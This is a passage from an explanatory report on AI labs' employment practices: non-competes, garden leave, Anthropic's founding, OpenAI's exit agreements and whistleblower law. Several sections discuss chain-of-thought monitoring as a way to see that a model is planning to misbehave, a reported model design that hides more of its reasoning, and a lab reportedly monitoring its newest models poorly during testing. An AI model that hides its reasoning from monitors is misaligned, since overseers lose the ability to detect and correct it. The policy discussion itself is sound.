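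But Conti measured commercial risk, the chance that a company wastes its own money. A lab that spends $500 million on an entirely new kind of model, which probably won't work, takes a large commercial risk but may endanger nobody. Training a model ten times larger with a proven method is a much safer investment, because the model will almost certainly sell, but that model could be far more dangerous. Some commercially risky projects would be good for safety. Research on reading a model's intentions from its internal workings might easily fail, for example, and a company would be more willing to fund it if rivals couldn't hire the team that succeeded. Other risky projects, if they succeeded, could give a model abilities that its testers don't know to look for. Conti's result is therefore a reason to doubt that non-competes make companies cautious in general, but only weak evidence that they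 would make AI more dangerous.

### How long a wait would help

The best safety argument for limits is that they slow the spread of know-how, which extends the leader's lead and gives it more room to be careful. How much limits help depends on how far behind the follower is. The follower in the earlier example would spend half its time repeating the leader's failed experiments unless a recruit steered it away from them. If a limit delays her start, the follower works through some of those failures itself while it waits.

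| Wait before she can start | Time saved if the follower is 6 months behind | Time saved if it is 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | None | 3 months |

A six-month wait is as effective as a twelve-month one against a close rival, but a third of the advantage remains even after a year if the rival is distant. The table covers only what she remembers about particular experiments. Her skill at running large training runs would fade somewhat over a year but would still be useful.

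Limits on hiring also don't stop know-how from spreading in other ways. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads rarely last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That gap is in test scores, which don't translate directly into months of lead. Some researchers did move from American labs to Chinese ones, but published papers, cheaper training methods and copying from rivals' models probably explain more of the change than hiring does. If so, making researchers wait before joining a rival would lengthen American labs' leads over each other more than their leads over China.

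### Who would be stuck

The same limits would make it harder for people to leave a reckless lab for another company. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that two senior OpenAI employees resigned in March 2026, citing values and principles, shortly after the company agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, said that surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons deserved more deliberation than they had received. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, joined Anthropic and praised its values. Under a non-compete, both could still have resigned, but Schwarzer couldn't have started his new job.

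Non-competes also weaken the position of researchers who stay. In the earlier example, a researcher's work was worth $20 million a year to her lab and $12 million to a rival, and she settled for $16 million. With an unpaid one-year non-compete, she would earn nothing in the first year after leaving, so the halfway point at which she settles falls to $10 million for that year. The lab would then lose $10 million in that year if she left, up from $4 million, which should make it listen to her more. But she would also lose $10 million, up from $4 million, so the lab knows she is less likely to leave.

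Garden leave harms a researcher less than an unpaid wait between jobs, because her employer keeps paying her. How much less depends on whether that pay includes shares. If she earns $1 million in salary and $15 million in shares that stop vesting when she resigns, garden leave on full salary protects only a sixteenth of her income.

Fewer labs would also mean that fewer people decide how to build AI. Models of AI races differ on whether an extra competitor makes everyone more reckless, and they usually leave out the risk that one very powerful company might misuse its position. If only two labs remained and both were careless, researchers who objected to both could avoid them only by giving up work on frontier models.

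Researchers can avoid limits on changing employers by moving abroad, as Michigan's inventors did by moving to other states. DeepMind's rules may already encourage this, since a British researcher who expects to change jobs several times has a reason to start her career in San Francisco instead of London.

### Anthropic's founders under a one-year ban

Both sets of arguments apply to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei and six other senior people left OpenAI in December 2020 to start the company. Nearly a dozen other employees also left within weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima.

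No non-compete stopped Anthropic's founders, but they accepted some limits when they left OpenAI. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic on the exit terms, which the founders called the "divorce". They had a few weeks to recruit anyone they wanted from OpenAI, and in return promised not to recruit its staff for the following year. They could also take some internal research documents.

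A one-year non-compete that kept Anthropic's founders from starting the company until December 2021 wouldn't have protected many secrets, because OpenAI had published its main findings on how models improve with scale, and its paper on GPT-3, during 2020. Several of the founders had helped write those papers. They mostly took with them their skill and their ability to work together.

The delay could still have slowed the race. Amodei says Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back to avoid an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, and in November 2022 told their staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Google and Meta rushed to catch up.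 If Anthropic had been founded a year later, there would probably have been no rumours, and OpenAI might have waited for its next model, GPT-4. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so waiting for it would have postponed the rush by only about four months.

The ban might also have prevented Anthropic from being founded. A dozen people would have had to go a year without working, either unpaid or paid by OpenAI, and some might have given up. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses. If the ban had delayed that fundraising by a year, those businesses would already have been bankrupt. But by then ChatGPT had made other investors eager to back AI companies, so the founders could probably have raised money from people more interested in profit.

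Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei asked for its safety team to have a veto over new products, expecting a refusal but hoping to force a compromise. A non-compete would have weakened his position, but he didn't get the veto even with a very good alternative to staying. Being free to leave let the founders start their own company, where Jan Leike, Schwarzer and others could later go.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI was good for safety. Anthropic does a lot of safety research, but it also gave OpenAI a rival that has since overtaken it in value, according to The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation*. Nobody could have known in 2021 that this would happen. Amodei was then planning a lab of about 50 people and expected building AGI to cost roughly $10 billion in total, about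 what Anthropic now spends on computing in one quarter. A regulator deciding whether to let the founders go would have seen a small, careful research group. Non-competes apply equally to people who leave to do careful research and people who leave to race harder, and Anthropic's founders arguably did both.

### Narrower limits

Labs could agree not to recruit from each other's safety teams. This would stop a racing lab from hiring away the people who test a careful lab's models. But it would be a no-poach agreement, with the legal problems that involves, and it would hurt safety researchers. If it lowered their pay by Gibson's 5.6%, someone on $1.5 million would lose $84,000 a year, while colleagues in capability work would lose nothing. Some would switch to capability work, and students would have less reason to choose safety. A lab could do more good, without needing its rivals' agreement,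 by promising safety recruits in their contracts that it won't reassign them to capability work without their consent.

Short paid leave for departing staff who know critical secrets is a better idea. Suppose a lab names 100 people who know its whole training recipe, and 20 of them leave each year. If each earns $4 million a year, including shares, three months of full pay for those 20 would cost the lab $20 million a year. That is about 0.2% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. In the example above, the leave would halve what a close rival gained from each recruit.

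In California such leave would probably have to be voluntary, since the courts could treat compulsory leave as a non-compete. A rival in a hurry could then offer a researcher an extra $1 million to decline the leave, and would do so for the recruits with the most valuable knowledge. California or Congress would have to change the law to make the leave binding.

Lawmakers would need to cap the number of people a lab could name, or it would name everyone. They should exempt researchers who go to a university, a government institute or an outside evaluator such as METR, because these places don't compete to build frontier models. A researcher who joins a rival's safety team is a harder case, since she knows the same secrets as anyone else. She could start at once if the rival agreed to keep her out of capability work for the three months. Shares due to vest during the leave should still vest,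 so that a researcher worried about safety doesn't lose money by leaving.

Labs can protect secrets without restricting anyone's next job by letting fewer people see the full details of how a model is built, checking for large downloads before someone leaves, and enforcing confidentiality agreements. In a May 2026 letter to a mortgage company, Ferguson described confidentiality agreements, and promises not to solicit the old employer's customers or staff, as less restrictive alternatives to non-competes, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Warning Letter Highlights New Risks for Employers*. But showing a researcher only part of a project makes her less likely to notice that the whole project is dangerous, even as it makes her less useful to a rival.

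## Would protecting researchers who speak up make AI development safer?

A researcher who notices that a project is dangerous may still be unable to tell anyone outside the lab. She has influence because she is hard to replace, but her contract can stop her from using it. A non-disparagement clause bars her from criticising the company, and a confidentiality clause bars her from revealing what she learned there, which at a frontier lab includes almost everything worth warning people about.

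Shares make these clauses much stronger. The engineer in the earlier example would normally lose only her unvested $33 million by resigning. If her employer could also cancel her vested shares, she could lose another $33 million, and that threat could last long after she left. A private company can also shut former staff out of its tender offers, leaving them with shares they can't sell. The threat of being shut out is much weaker at Anthropic now that its staff can sell on the stock market.

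### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he had to sign it to be sure of keeping shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of those shares at nearly $2 million.

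On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. They barred people from criticising OpenAI and even from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested shares. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back vested shares and never would, and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares and to decide who could take part in tender offers. By May 23 OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

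The agreements had silenced people for years, but OpenAI abandoned them within a week after they became public. Competition for staff may have helped, because OpenAI was trying to hire people who could now read what they would have to sign when they left. Bad publicity and doubts about whether the terms were legal could also explain the reversal.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to make four commitments:

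- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

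### The firings of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the steps it writes down before answering, which can show that it is planning to misbehave. In the summer of 2026, Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. He says he also gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Greenblatt also worked on.

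On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI fired all three on October 1, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports.

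OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In its full statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers published, but doesn't describe the breach.

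The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says his managers told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says they told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself wasn't the problem.

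OpenAI has published no evidence of a leak, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. It still works with outside evaluators, though the three feared it would stop. But the lack of a clear explanation does harm even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. Suppose a researcher with $10 million of unvested shares thinks that a frank call to METR carries a 2% chance of dismissal. The call costs her $200,000 on average, so she may decide not to make it. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. The three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* calls this request a key early test of the company. Clear rules would make staff less afraid without giving away any secrets.

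OpenAI had fired people in disputed circumstances before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, though he said that what he shared was a harmless brainstorming document. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies.

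### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The table draws on the text of the California law published by Counsel Stack (2025) and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

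| | SB 53 | EU rules | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Past and present employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Past and present employees and contractors |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
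| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and internal investigators |
| If the employer retaliates | Courts can block the retaliation and award legal fees | Compensation, and penalties set by each country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

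California's SB 53 leaves out many of the researchers who are hardest to replace. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the act covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Someone who leads pretraining might therefore not qualify. An older California law would still protect her if she reported lawbreaking, but not if she reported a danger that broke no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible.

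The danger also has to be very large. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A warning that a model might help thieves steal $300 million wouldn't count. The federal bill has no such minimum, so it could cover that warning if the danger were specific enough.

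SB 53 is stronger once a case reaches court. An employee only has to show that her warning contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. Korbak and Balesni might have a claim based on the warnings they gave inside OpenAI. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, because neither covers disclosures to outside evaluators.

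The EU rules allow people to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The rules protect only reports of lawbreaking, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be illegal. The main weakness of the whistleblowing rules is that most frontier research takes place outside the EU, in California and London.

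Under the federal bill, a researcher on $1 million a year who won her case after two years would get $4 million in back pay, plus interest. The bill doesn't mention shares, so she would have to recover her unvested stock, a much larger loss, through reinstatement or damages. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to take away these rights or force disputes into private arbitration.

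Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was still unresolved in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again under the new Democratic majorities. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unless those rules included whistleblower protection, AI staff in California could end up with less protection than they have now.

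### Does protection lead to more reports and fewer violations?

Nobody has tested whistleblower protection at AI companies, so the best evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the financial regulator did. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed.

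Money made a large difference. In health care, where whistleblowers can collect a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) estimated that a 2010 law that added rewards and stronger protection in finance reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies it newly exposed to whistleblowers. This is good evidence that whistleblower laws can prevent violations, but it doesn't show how well protection would work without rewards, which the federal AI bill doesn't offer.

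Legal protection can also be hard to use. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees who reported fraud at listed companies. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that only 3.6% of the whistleblowers who complained of retaliation in the law's first three years won at the initial stage, and 6.5% won on appeal. Some of the complaints were presumably weak. But the federal AI bill would also send complaints to the Department of Labor, under the same procedures, although employees could take their case to a jury if the department took longer than 180 days to decide.

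Making protection easier to get may also lead to more false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protecting people based only on their beliefs increased both truthful and fraudulent reports. The fraudulent reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Requiring some factual evidence reduced the problem. This matters for AI because even well-informed researchers disagree about what is dangerous.

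Aviation offers a different model. In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood instructions from air traffic control and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes from every airline, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for accidental violations that they report within ten days. Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much the reports helped.

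AI companies have no equivalent. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents, but three of the four kinds it lists involve harm that has already happened. A near miss at one lab could therefore remain unknown to the others.

Even a modest increase in reporting could matter. If ten people know about a hidden danger and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Raising each person's chance to 10% raises the total to 65%. If the lab lets only three people know, the same protection raises it from 14% to just 27%. (These figures assume that people decide independently, whereas frightened colleagues may all stay silent together.)

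### When the secret is the danger

AI companies reply that leaks are themselves a safety risk. A leaked design can shorten a careful lab's lead and spread a dangerous idea. After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. News that a rival had profited from such a design could encourage that race. Anthropic has offered METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but excludes model architectures because it thinks they are especially likely to leak.

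This is a good reason not to protect someone who posts a training recipe online, but a weaker one for keeping designs from every outsider, because the safety concern in the dispute over Astra was the design itself. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may not be able to tell whether the model's written reasoning will remain readable.

Confidential reports to government avoid most of this conflict. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. But the officials need to understand what they receive, and government institutes struggle to hire people who can. A researcher might reasonably think that METR would make better use of her warning than the attorney general. Lawmakers could approve certain outside evaluators to receive protected reports and bind them to secrecy.

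### Warnings that companies ignore

Speaking up doesn't help if the people who hear the warning still want to beat their competitors. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The letter relies on New York Times reporting, and better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in. But if the account is right, the employees had already spoken up, and protection from retaliation would not have changed the answer they got.

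They could have gone to the government, but it might not have been able to do much. SB 53 doesn't let officials stop a training run. A large company that breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic spends that much on computing about every 13 minutes. Financial whistleblowers have more effect partly because the authorities they report to can impose heavy fines and bring criminal charges.

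Protection is more useful when the danger is hidden from someone who would act on it, such as a board, a regulator or a customer. It does less to prevent the racing described earlier, because companies in those models know the chance of disaster and race anyway. But if companies or governments agreed to slow down, each would need to know whether the others were keeping their word. A lab could hide a training run from outsiders more easily than from the dozens of people working on it, and those people would be more likely to report it if they wouldn't lose their jobs and shares for doing so.
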